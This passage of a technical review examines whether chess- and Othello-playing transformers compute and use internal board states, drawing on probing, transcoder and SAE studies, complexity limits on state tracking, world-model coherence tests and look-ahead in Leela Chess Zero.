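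PGN usually omits the starting square, and finding it for a knight move can require more than knowing where the knights stand. Suppose White has knights on c3 and g1, which could both jump to e2, and a black bishop on b4 pins the c3 knight to the king on e1. PGN then writes the g1 knight's move as "Ne2", because the other knight cannot legally move. The model has to account for the pin to mark g1 as empty instead of c3.

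Some moves also change squares other than the two they name. In UCI, "e1g1" also moves a rook from h1 to f1, but only if the piece on e1 is a king. "e5d6" can be an en passant capture, which removes a pawn from d5. If a queen came from a promotion, its chain of moves leads back to a pawn's starting square. The arrangement of pieces also doesn't fully determine the legal moves. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) represents the full state with 75 labels, one for each square and 11 for whose turn it is, castling rights, en passant and the move counters.

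### One move at a time, or many at once

Let B(t, l) be the board that layer l has computed after move t. The obvious method is to update the board from the previous move:

B(t, l) = update(B(t − 1, l − 1), move t)

The layer number drops by one because attention in layer l can read only what layer l − 1 produced for earlier tokens. Each layer therefore adds one move, so 8 layers cover only 8 moves. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 LessWrong post, makes the same point about Othello. By the time the network can read the finished board for an earlier move, it has already finished computing the current one. Othello-GPT has 8 layers, and Othello games can last up to 60 moves.

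A network could cover many more moves by combining them before it knows the position. For example, "e2e4" and "e4d5" combine into "whatever was on e2 is now on d5". Two such summaries merge into one that covers four moves, and two of those merge into one that covers eight. After k rounds of merging, a summary covers 2^k moves. A game with 40 moves by each player has 80 in total, so it would need 7 rounds (2^7 = 128).

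This method is difficult because each summary has to account for all 64 squares, and the effect of "e1g1" depends on whether a king is on e1. In PGN, "Nf3" doesn't specify a starting square to put in a summary. The experiments on Chess-GPT don't show that the model works this way. One test would be to find the first layer at which a probe identifies pieces that have made one, two, four or eight moves in the UCI chess GPT. If the model merges moves in this way, each doubling should delay identification by about the same number of layers.

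### The theoretical limit

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, define chess state tracking as finding the final position from a starting position and a list of moves written as start and end squares. They prove that this is at least as hard as tracking five objects through a long series of swaps.

The construction puts a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. One sequence of twelve moves swaps the pieces on a8 and c8. The piece on a8 travels through a7 and c7 to c8, and the piece on c8 travels through c6 and a6 to a8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Rooks and queens can both make all of these moves, so the written moves are the same wherever the rook is. A list of swaps can therefore be written as a list of chess moves, and a model must track every swap to determine whether the rook ends up on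 a8.

The swapping problem is complete for a class of problems called NC¹, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class. Circuits can solve NC¹ problems if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Earlier work had shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows. These circuits can use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track chess in this notation for move lists of every length.

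The result applies as the input grows without limit, so a model could still track the board accurately in games of ordinary length. A network with enough layers for 7 rounds of merging could in principle handle 128 moves. The proof also leaves out the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw. Five pieces have only 120 possible orders, so a long series of swaps must keep returning to the same positions, and a real game would end in a draw.

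Merrill and colleagues add that standard notation (PGN) may make the task easier. In their construction, PGN would mark the rook's moves with "R" and the queens' with "Q", so the last black move beginning with "R" would give the rook's location. The theorem therefore applies more directly to the UCI chess GPT than to Chess-GPT.

They also trained models to combine long sequences of elements from three 60-element mathematical groups, and recorded the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90% accuracy. For the two groups where the order of elements matters, transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer, while a recurrent network, which updates a stored state at each step, needed only one. But the problem for one of those two groups is in TC⁰, so the theory doesn't explain why transformers needed more depth for it. Transformers may be unable to express a constant-depth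 solution, or they may have trouble learning one.

### Human games and random games

Walker and Lyons measured the same kind of difficulty in chess. They trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on 10 million Lichess games, with one token per move, and counted a prediction as correct only if all 75 labels were right. With one or two layers, the transformer did much worse than the recurrent networks. On human games, performance largely levelled off by four layers. On random legal games of the same length, the networks still differed clearly at six layers, the most they tested.

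Random games follow the same rules, so a network that had learned a fully general way of updating the board should handle them equally well. Walker and Lyons suggest that networks can do well on human games by relying partly on memorised openings and common arrangements of pieces. For example, a castled white king usually has a pawn on g2, so a network could guess the pawn without checking every move. However, these networks learned from the correct board at every step, while Chess-GPT was trained only to predict the next character. The results therefore show only what an architecture can learn about the board with direct instruction.

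*Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025), a workshop paper, proposes an algorithm by which a GPT-2-style transformer trained to continue games in PGN computes the board. Any such algorithm has to include a way to find the square a piece has left, even in cases like the pinned knight. Researchers have traced individual steps of the computation in Othello, which has simpler rules.

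### Local rules in Othello-GPT

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes an attempt to reverse-engineer how Othello-GPT computes the board. Working out which squares are occupied is the easy part. For the latest move, the token and a neuron in the first layer both mark the square as occupied. One attention head in the first layer brings in the previous move, and another brings in the move before that. The researchers suspected that other heads cover earlier moves but did not check.

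Working out who owns each disc is harder. The researchers traced one rule in detail, which a single neuron in the second layer implements:

If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved.

Under the rules of Othello, a move to A4 captures the discs on B4 and C4 if both belong to the opponent and D4 belongs to the player. The neuron's activation doesn't depend on the discs' colours. It does depend on whether B4 is occupied, because a first-layer neuron suppresses it unless B4 appeared earlier in the game. If B4 or C4 still belongs to the opponent after the move, the neuron's rule gives the wrong answer, and later layers have to correct it. The neuron works only for these squares, not for the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

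The researchers' best guess is that Othello-GPT combines many rules of this kind, each usually but not always right. As further evidence, they found that the probe's reading of a square often rises and falls over the first five layers before settling. However, they trained the probe on a later layer and applied it to every layer, so some of this movement may come from the probe.

They found similar local detectors for legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, and 610 neurons detected groups of these patterns with an F1 above 0.99. Removing one of these neurons from layers 4 to 7 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average, so the network doesn't depend heavily on any single one. Removing one from the last layer raised the probability by 15%. The researchers think the last layer evens out the probabilities of legal moves because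 the training games consist of randomly chosen legal moves.

They could not rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm. Another commenter on the post argued that a compact algorithm might look like a collection of unrelated rules if a network ran it in parallel. For example, a standard circuit for adding binary numbers in a fixed number of steps consists of small logical checks, none of which resembles addition. In this view, the rules amount to a compact algorithm if a short description could generate all of them. If the neuron for A4 had a counterpart for every other square and direction, Othello-GPT would in effect have one capture rule, copied many times. If the neurons covered only the most common captures, they would be better described as heuristics.

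### Transcoders and decision trees

An SAE rebuilds an activation, so its features describe what information is present at one point in the network. A transcoder instead learns to imitate an MLP. It receives the MLP's input x and approximates the MLP's output through a small number of active features:

h = JumpReLU(W_e x + b_e)

MLP(x) ≈ W_d h + b_d

The JumpReLU sets any feature below its threshold to zero. A feature's row of W_e determines what it responds to, and its column of W_d determines what it adds to the residual stream. A transcoder is therefore better suited to studying how a network works out the board from the moves.

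In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a 6-layer transformer that had learned 6×6 Othello from about 5.7 million random games. When Zhang took as many of the transformer's top predictions as there were legal moves, 99.62% of them were legal. A linear probe's accuracy at classifying squares as mine, yours or empty rose from 79% after the first layer to 98% after the fifth. Zhang trained the transcoders and SAEs to preserve the transformer's next-move predictions, and replacing any layer's computation with one of them lowered the share of legal predictions by at most 0.33 percentage points.

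To find out what each feature responds to, Zhang fitted a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) to predict when the feature is active. The questions drew on roughly 700 facts about the board and the moves so far. The table gives the share of features whose activity a tree matched closely. The thesis numbers its layers from 0, so its layer 0 is layer 1 here.

| Layer | Transcoder, F1 above 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 above 0.90 | SAE, F1 above 0.99 | SAE, F1 above 0.90 |
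|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.1% | 85% | 35.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 76% | 28.2% | 61% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 68% | 20.7% | 64% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 49% | 15.4% | 64% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 58% | 10.2% | 59% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 71% | 6.8% | 43% |

Zhang concludes that early layers compute simple facts and later ones build complex representations. But the steady decline depends on the strict threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, the share for transcoders falls until layer 4 and then rises, and the share for SAEs is highest in the middle layers. Zhang notes that many of the matches in the last layer come from deep trees that are hard for people to understand, so a match can have a high F1 without offering a simple explanation.

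The 58.1% is 150 of the 258 features that were active often enough for Zhang to analyse, out of 543 that were ever active. Zhang fitted the trees to samples with equal numbers of active and inactive cases. If the F1 scores come from the same samples, they may be too high for ordinary games. For example, a tree that correctly identifies 99% of active cases and wrongly marks 1% of inactive ones as active has an F1 of 0.99 on a balanced sample. An average first-layer feature is active on about 2.5% of inputs, and at that rate the same tree would have a precision of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.83.

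Many of the simplest features concern the list of moves rather than who owns a disc. One first-layer feature is active until a player moves to either of two particular squares. One fifth-layer feature detects whether a particular square holds an opponent's disc, with an F1 of 0.96. Most of the fifth-layer features that Zhang could not interpret appeared to compute which discs a move captures. So the trees explain the start of the computation well but much less about captures, the hard part of tracking an Othello board.

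Zhang also changed features while the network was running. In the first layer, swapping the strengths of the features for two different moves made the network respond as if the other move had occurred. The probability of a reply that was legal only after the substituted move rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In the fifth layer, switching off nine features for an opponent's disc on one square raised the probability of a move that was legal only without that disc from 0.02% to 7.4%. But the combined probability of the moves that needed the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%, so most of the network's original representation of the board seems to have survived. All six of Zhang's interventions used the same game, so they show that particular features can matter but not how often they do.

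### From Othello to chess

The Othello results don't transfer directly, because chess pieces move. In UCI notation, a square that hasn't appeared in the moves still has its original contents, unless castling moved a rook to or from it. So "this square has not appeared" would be a useful first-layer feature in chess too. But once a square has appeared, its token may mark an arrival or a departure, and identifying the piece requires the rest of the chain of moves.

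Experiments on chess models have shown at which layers board information appears, but they have shown less about how the model computes it. Karvonen and colleagues found very little board information in the output of Chess-GPT's first layer, and probes become more accurate over several layers. Either local rules or repeated merging of moves could produce this gradual improvement, so the improvement doesn't distinguish between them. Results from small Othello models are similarly ambiguous. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports linear information about the board even in a model with one layer and one attention head, but some of that information could come from simple facts such as who placed each disc, as in Garg's baseline classifier.

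Lin and colleagues used transcoder-like methods on Leela Chess Zero, but that network never has to compute the board from moves. A researcher could fit Zhang's kind of decision tree to the SAEs for each layer of the UCI chess GPT, using questions such as "which square did the last piece to reach d5 come from?" But the early-layer SAEs lose most of the board information, so transcoders trained on the MLPs would probably be more informative. Testing the resulting rules on random legal games would help separate general rules for moving pieces from guesses that work only because people tend to play similar moves.

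## Does a board inside the model amount to a world model?

Researchers use "world model" for several different things, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one of them for evidence for another. At least four claims about a chess-playing language model are worth keeping apart:

| The board is | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Decodable | a probe can read the position from the model's activations |
| Used | the model's moves depend on that internal position |
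| Path-independent | different games that reach the same position lead to the same internal state |
| General | the state stays correct in unfamiliar games and supports prediction beyond the next move |

The claims get roughly stronger down the table. Linear probes show that the board can be decoded from Chess-GPT and the UCI chess GPT, and edits along the probes' directions are good evidence that both models use it. SAE features are further evidence that the board can be decoded, but the SAE edits tried so far add almost nothing to the evidence that the models use it.

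Being able to decode a board from a model's activations is weak evidence of a world model, especially if the probe is powerful. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) used probes on a language model's activations to identify the type of hand a poker player held, with accuracies of about 98% for non-linear probes and 80% for linear ones. The information was strongest in the earliest layers, so the non-linear probes may have computed some of it from the cards themselves.

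### Different games, same position

The openings "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6" and "1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5" lead to the same position. An ordinary chess program would store the same board after both. Davis and colleagues tested whether the UCI chess GPT does something similar. If u₁ and u₂ are two different lists of moves and f(u) is the activation at the end of a list, they wanted to know whether

Board(u₁) = Board(u₂) implies f(u₁) ≈ f(u₂)

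They grouped 200,000 lists of moves by the final arrangement of the pieces and kept the groups with about ten or more members. Within each group, they measured the cosine similarity between activations, then subtracted the average similarity for the wider population of games. The table gives this difference for five layers, where layer 0 is the input embeddings. The effect size is the difference divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the similarities between random pairs. The spread in the table is calculated from the other two columns.

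| Layer | Extra similarity for the same position | Spread among random pairs | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 3.61 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 7.01 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 7.60 |

Davis and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is path-independent, but the test shows only that, at every layer, games that reached the same position had more similar activations than chance would predict (p < 0.001).

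Two games that reach the same position have more similar input embeddings than two random games, even before the network has computed anything about the board. This is because they have usually taken the same number of moves, and many also end with the same move. A stricter test would compare them with games of the same length that end with the same move but reach a position that differs by one piece.

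The effect sizes also exaggerate the growth across layers. From layer 3 to layer 12, the effect size rises more than sevenfold, but the extra similarity rises only 2.4-fold. The rest of the increase comes from the shrinking spread among random pairs.

Activations from the same position can also be much more alike than random pairs and still differ substantially. Suppose random pairs at layer 12 have an average cosine similarity of 0.2, so that pairs from the same position average 0.9. Two activations of equal length with a similarity of 0.9 still differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.9) ≈ 45% of that length, which could easily include a misplaced piece. In the last layers, the activations might be similar mainly because the same moves are likely to come next.

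Two games that reach the same position shouldn't be required to produce identical activations. Chess-GPT tracks the players' skill as well as the board, and different move sequences can suggest players of different strengths. Two games with the same arrangement of pieces can also differ in whether a king may still castle. A good model should keep such differences while representing the pieces identically. Researchers could check this by applying the linear probe to both activations and comparing the decoded boards.

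Positions that so many different games share must also come mostly from openings or very short games, where memorised patterns are most useful. The result therefore suggests path independence early in the game, but provides little evidence about later positions, such as those at move 30.

### Legal moves without a coherent world

Another way to test path independence is to compare a model's predictions after two routes to the same state, without looking at its activations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed such tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* because they thought the usual test, whether the next predicted move is legal, was too easy.

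Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that predicts next moves perfectly must have recovered the rules completely. But they also show that a model can predict almost perfectly without having recovered anything. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

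Two states can allow the same next moves and still differ. Suppose two chess games reach the same position, with pieces between White's king on e1 and both rooks, but the king has moved and returned in one game and has never moved in the other. The same next moves are legal in both games, and the difference appears only after White clears a path and tries to castle. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two distinct states, some continuation is legal from one but not the other, but that continuation may be many moves long.

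Vafa and colleagues therefore test whole continuations. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. They use three scores:

- Compression precision starts with two sequences that lead to the same state. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after one sequence, and the model fails if it rejects any of them after the other.
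- Distinction recall starts with two sequences that lead to different states. It is the share of the continuations that truly separate the states that the model also treats as separating them.
- Distinction precision is the share of the continuations separating the two sequences in the model's predictions that also separate the real states.

They applied these tests to models trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan and to the two Othello models from Li and colleagues:

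| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello-GPT (random games) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Both taxi models chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe read the current intersection from the shortest-route model's activations with 91% accuracy. But that model usually accepted different continuations after two routes to the same place. On this test, called compression, the random-walk model scored 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn and 50% when they compared longer continuations.

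They also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. This map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

This incoherence had practical effects. The shortest-route model gave valid directions for 99% of trips, but that share fell to 66% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with its least likely legal turn, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. In Othello, when they replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed 5% of games legally, while Othello-GPT completed 97%.

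The compression score probably underrates models trained on human games. Such a model should give a very low probability to a legal but terrible move. If two openings lead to the same position, it may give that move 1.1% after one and 0.9% after the other because the openings suggest different players. Since these probabilities fall on either side of the 1% threshold, this would count as a failure even if both internal boards were perfect. In random Othello games, every legal move is equally likely, so its probability is usually far above the threshold. The detour results are harder to explain away because they count illegal moves.

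Vafa and colleagues did not test chess. Chess-GPT and the UCI chess GPT learned from human games, like the championship model, but from far more of them. It is unclear how much the extra games make up for the narrow range of positions that people reach.

The closest equivalent in chess is the adversarial test by Balogh and Jelasity, in which an opponent plays legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. They call a model sound if it never generates an invalid move, even if there are valid moves it would never generate. None of their models was sound, whether trained on random or high-quality games, though some training methods and datasets improved soundness greatly. This result rules out a board that the model always maintains and follows when choosing moves, but because an adversary looks for the worst case, the model could still have a board that is correct in nearly every ordinary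 game.

### Learning a new task

A world model should also be useful for tasks other than the one it was learned from. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by retraining models on small amounts of new data and examining how they generalised.

For Othello, the researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained an existing model to predict the labels for a small set of games. They repeated this with many sets of labels. If the model generalises from the board, two games that reach the same board should get the same prediction each time, and two games that reach different boards should not consistently get the same one. They scored each property on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

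| Transformer | Same board, same prediction | Different boards, different predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Already trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning to predict Othello moves did not help the transformer treat identical boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. Four other architectures did get better at treating identical boards alike. The Mamba network's score on this measure, for example, rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

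Vafa and colleagues then found that all the models were more likely to confuse two different boards if the boards had the same legal moves. When the researchers retrained a model to output the complete board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They suggest that these models recover only "enough of" the board to calculate the next move.

In another experiment, a transformer predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. The researchers then retrained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. They found a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. When they ran the same search on networks with access to the true masses and positions, they found Newton's law every time.

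The Othello result has some weaknesses as evidence against an internal board. A model that stores each square along its own direction would naturally give similar predictions for boards that differ by one disc. The second score penalises this because its labels are random and unrelated to how similar the boards are. Boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in general, which could explain part of the grouping. The models may also have been weaker than Othello-GPT. The paper gives their rate of legal predictions as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another.

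The low scores also don't contradict the linear probe results. A probe is trained on thousands of labelled games and finds the board if a suitable direction exists. The retraining test measures which of its many internal properties a model generalises from when it has only a few examples and no indication of which property matters. A chess model could have an accurate board that a probe finds easily and still generalise from something else, such as the latest moves or the players' skill. Researchers could repeat the test on Chess-GPT with simple labels, such as which side has more pieces, and compare the results with those from an untrained copy.

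### Are heuristics a world model?

Vafa and colleagues relate their 2025 results to the finding that Othello-GPT computes the board state using many local rules. The sceptical argument is that a collection of rules, each correct only in certain configurations, is not a model of Othello. It contains no general representation of a capture that the network could apply to a new part of the board or a new task. The rules predict well because together they cover the games in the training data, so they should fail on games unlike those.

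The reply is that a network can compute a correct and usable board by a messy method. The local rules write their results to the residual stream, where later layers read them, and changing those results changes the model's moves. Othello-GPT supports this reply. It scored 0.98 on compression and completed at least 96% of games legally at every rate of detours, even when the detours were the moves it assigned the lowest probability. If its computation is a bag of heuristics, those heuristics cover almost everything that can happen in a game.

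The two sides therefore disagree more about the definition of a world model than about the evidence. Someone who requires a compact set of rules will say that Othello-GPT may not have a world model, while someone who requires a reliable representation of the board will say that it does. For most practical purposes, it matters more how far the rules extend beyond the training data. A network trained on random games has to handle almost any configuration, but a chess model trained on human games could have rules only for the squares where knights usually stand.

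### Tracking unfamiliar chess games

Walker and Lyons found that even networks trained on the correct board track human games better than random games. The table gives the share of positions in which their largest networks, with six layers and 35 to 43 million parameters, got the complete state right. The last column covers only the contents of the 64 squares.

| Architecture | Human games | Random games of the same length | Full-length random games | Full-length random games, pieces only |
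|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% | 81.25% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% | 84.97% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% | 92.08% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% | 87.44% |

On human games, the transformer and the three recurrent networks (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet) look equally good. On random games of the same length, the transformer's state is wrong 2.62% of the time, about 65 times as often as on human games (0.04%). It tracks the state correctly from start to finish in 77% of these random games, compared with 99.6% of the human ones.

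Walker and Lyons checked two simple explanations for the gap. The first was that the random games contained unfamiliar tokens, but every move in them also appeared in the training data. The second was that the networks were just replaying training games on the human test. About 17% of the human test positions followed a sequence of moves that also began a training game, but accuracy stayed at 99.93% or higher without them. The networks seem to have learned methods for updating the board that work better in the kinds of position people reach.

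Full-length random games are harder partly because they last about 328 individual moves on average, compared with 69 for the human games. Some errors also have little to do with the board, because the complete state includes two move counters. Gated DeltaNet got both counters right only 66% of the time, which is why it comes last on the complete state but second on the pieces.

Smaller networks differed much more. With two layers, the transformer was right 74% of the time on human games and 39% on random games of the same length. The recurrent networks scored 97–99% on human games and 75–88% on random ones. With six layers, the transformer did slightly better than SLiCE on random games of the same length, so recurrence is not always an advantage once a network is deep enough.

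Chess-GPT and the UCI chess GPT have more layers than any of these networks, so their architecture should allow them to track unfamiliar games fairly well. But training them to predict the next move in human games rewards this ability less. A direct test would be to run the existing linear probes on random legal games with the same number of moves as human ones and measure how quickly the decoded boards become inaccurate.

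### General-purpose language models

Researchers can ask a general language model to describe the position in words, so they don't need its activations. Scoring the answer by comparing it with the correct description of the board treats every wrong square alike, even though a misplaced bishop may expose the king and a misplaced pawn in a corner may not affect the next move.

*Tracking World States with Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper by Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, instead compares the legal moves on the board the model describes with those on the real one. Suppose White has 30 legal moves on the real board, 5 of them with a bishop. If the model leaves out the bishop, and this opens 2 new moves for a rook, the described board has 25 of the real moves and 2 false ones. The mistake therefore has a measurable effect on play.

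This method works for any model that can answer questions, but it cannot detect every error. As the retrained Othello models showed, a wrong board can have exactly the same legal moves as the correct one. A perfect score would therefore show only that the model had recovered enough of the position to determine the legal next moves.

The paper reports that language models have trouble maintaining a coherent position over long sequences. *ChessQA* describes the same weakness in results from PGN2FEN, a benchmark in which a model reads a game's moves and writes out the final position. Both papers are from 2025 and do not cover models released in 2026, so they are weak evidence about the best current systems.

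A correct answer from a general model would also be ambiguous, because the model can write out the board after every move before it answers, keeping the position in the text rather than in its activations. Chess-GPT cannot do this because everything it writes is part of the game.

### Looking ahead

To count as general, a board must support prediction beyond the next move, which is the most demanding requirement. This can mean either that the model keeps playing legally for many moves, which the detour tests measure, or that it represents future moves before choosing the current one, as a player does when planning.

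The best evidence for planning comes from Leela Chess Zero, whose network receives the board as input. Jenner and colleagues studied it in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They selected tactical puzzles that have a single best line and are hard to solve without considering later moves. When White is to move, a network that plans should represent White's second move, the one after Black's reply, while choosing the first.

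The evidence that Leela looks ahead has three parts. Leela has one token per square, so researchers could replace the activation on a single square with one from another run and measure the effect on the chosen move. Replacing the activation on the square that White's second move would reach had an unusually large effect. They also found attention heads that seem to help the network consider the consequences of future moves, including one that carries information from the destination of the second move back to that of the first. A simple probe also predicted White's best second move with 92% accuracy.

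The probe shows that the move can be decoded, and the replacement experiments show that this information affects the output. Together they make a good case for look-ahead in these puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where they expected look-ahead, so the 92% does not estimate how often Leela plans in ordinary positions.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves. Accuracy falls with distance and is considerably lower at the seventh move, though still better than for a random network. The importance of future moves depends strongly on the type of puzzle, and in some types, changing any single attention head has little effect. Leela therefore doesn't seem to use a single procedure for looking ahead.

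Look-ahead also doesn't guarantee that the network plays the move it has found. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats these analyses on puzzles where the network abandons the correct move, and concludes that learned priors favouring certain kinds of move override the look-ahead.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) uses SAEs to look for plans in a chess-playing network. An ordinary SAE reconstructs one activation at a time, so it cannot separate features of the current position from features of what may follow. A contrastive SAE learns from pairs of game trajectories, which helps isolate what distinguishes one line of play from another. Poupart found features that appeared meaningful for the network's plans, but the analysis was mainly qualitative, so it is weaker evidence than experiments that change the network's output.

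These results show that a transformer can work out some consequences of a move in a single pass, without a separate search program. Chess-GPT could do this too. Strong players often choose a move for what it makes possible two turns later, so looking ahead would help a model predict their games.

Much of what was found in Leela does not carry over to Chess-GPT. Leela can use all its layers to choose a move, whereas Chess-GPT must first work out where the pieces are. Linear probes recover the board most accurately about three quarters of the way through Chess-GPT, which leaves few layers for planning from a finished board. Chess-GPT also has no token for each square, so researchers can't replace the activation at the destination square of a future move, as they did in Leela. Finding the best line is also less useful for a model that predicts the moves of average players.

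Researchers could look for planning in Chess-GPT by training a linear probe to predict the model's own move two turns later. They would have to compare the probe with a classifier that receives only the current position, because many future moves are easy to guess from the board. If the probe did clearly better, they could edit the activations along the probe's directions and check whether the model's current move changed.
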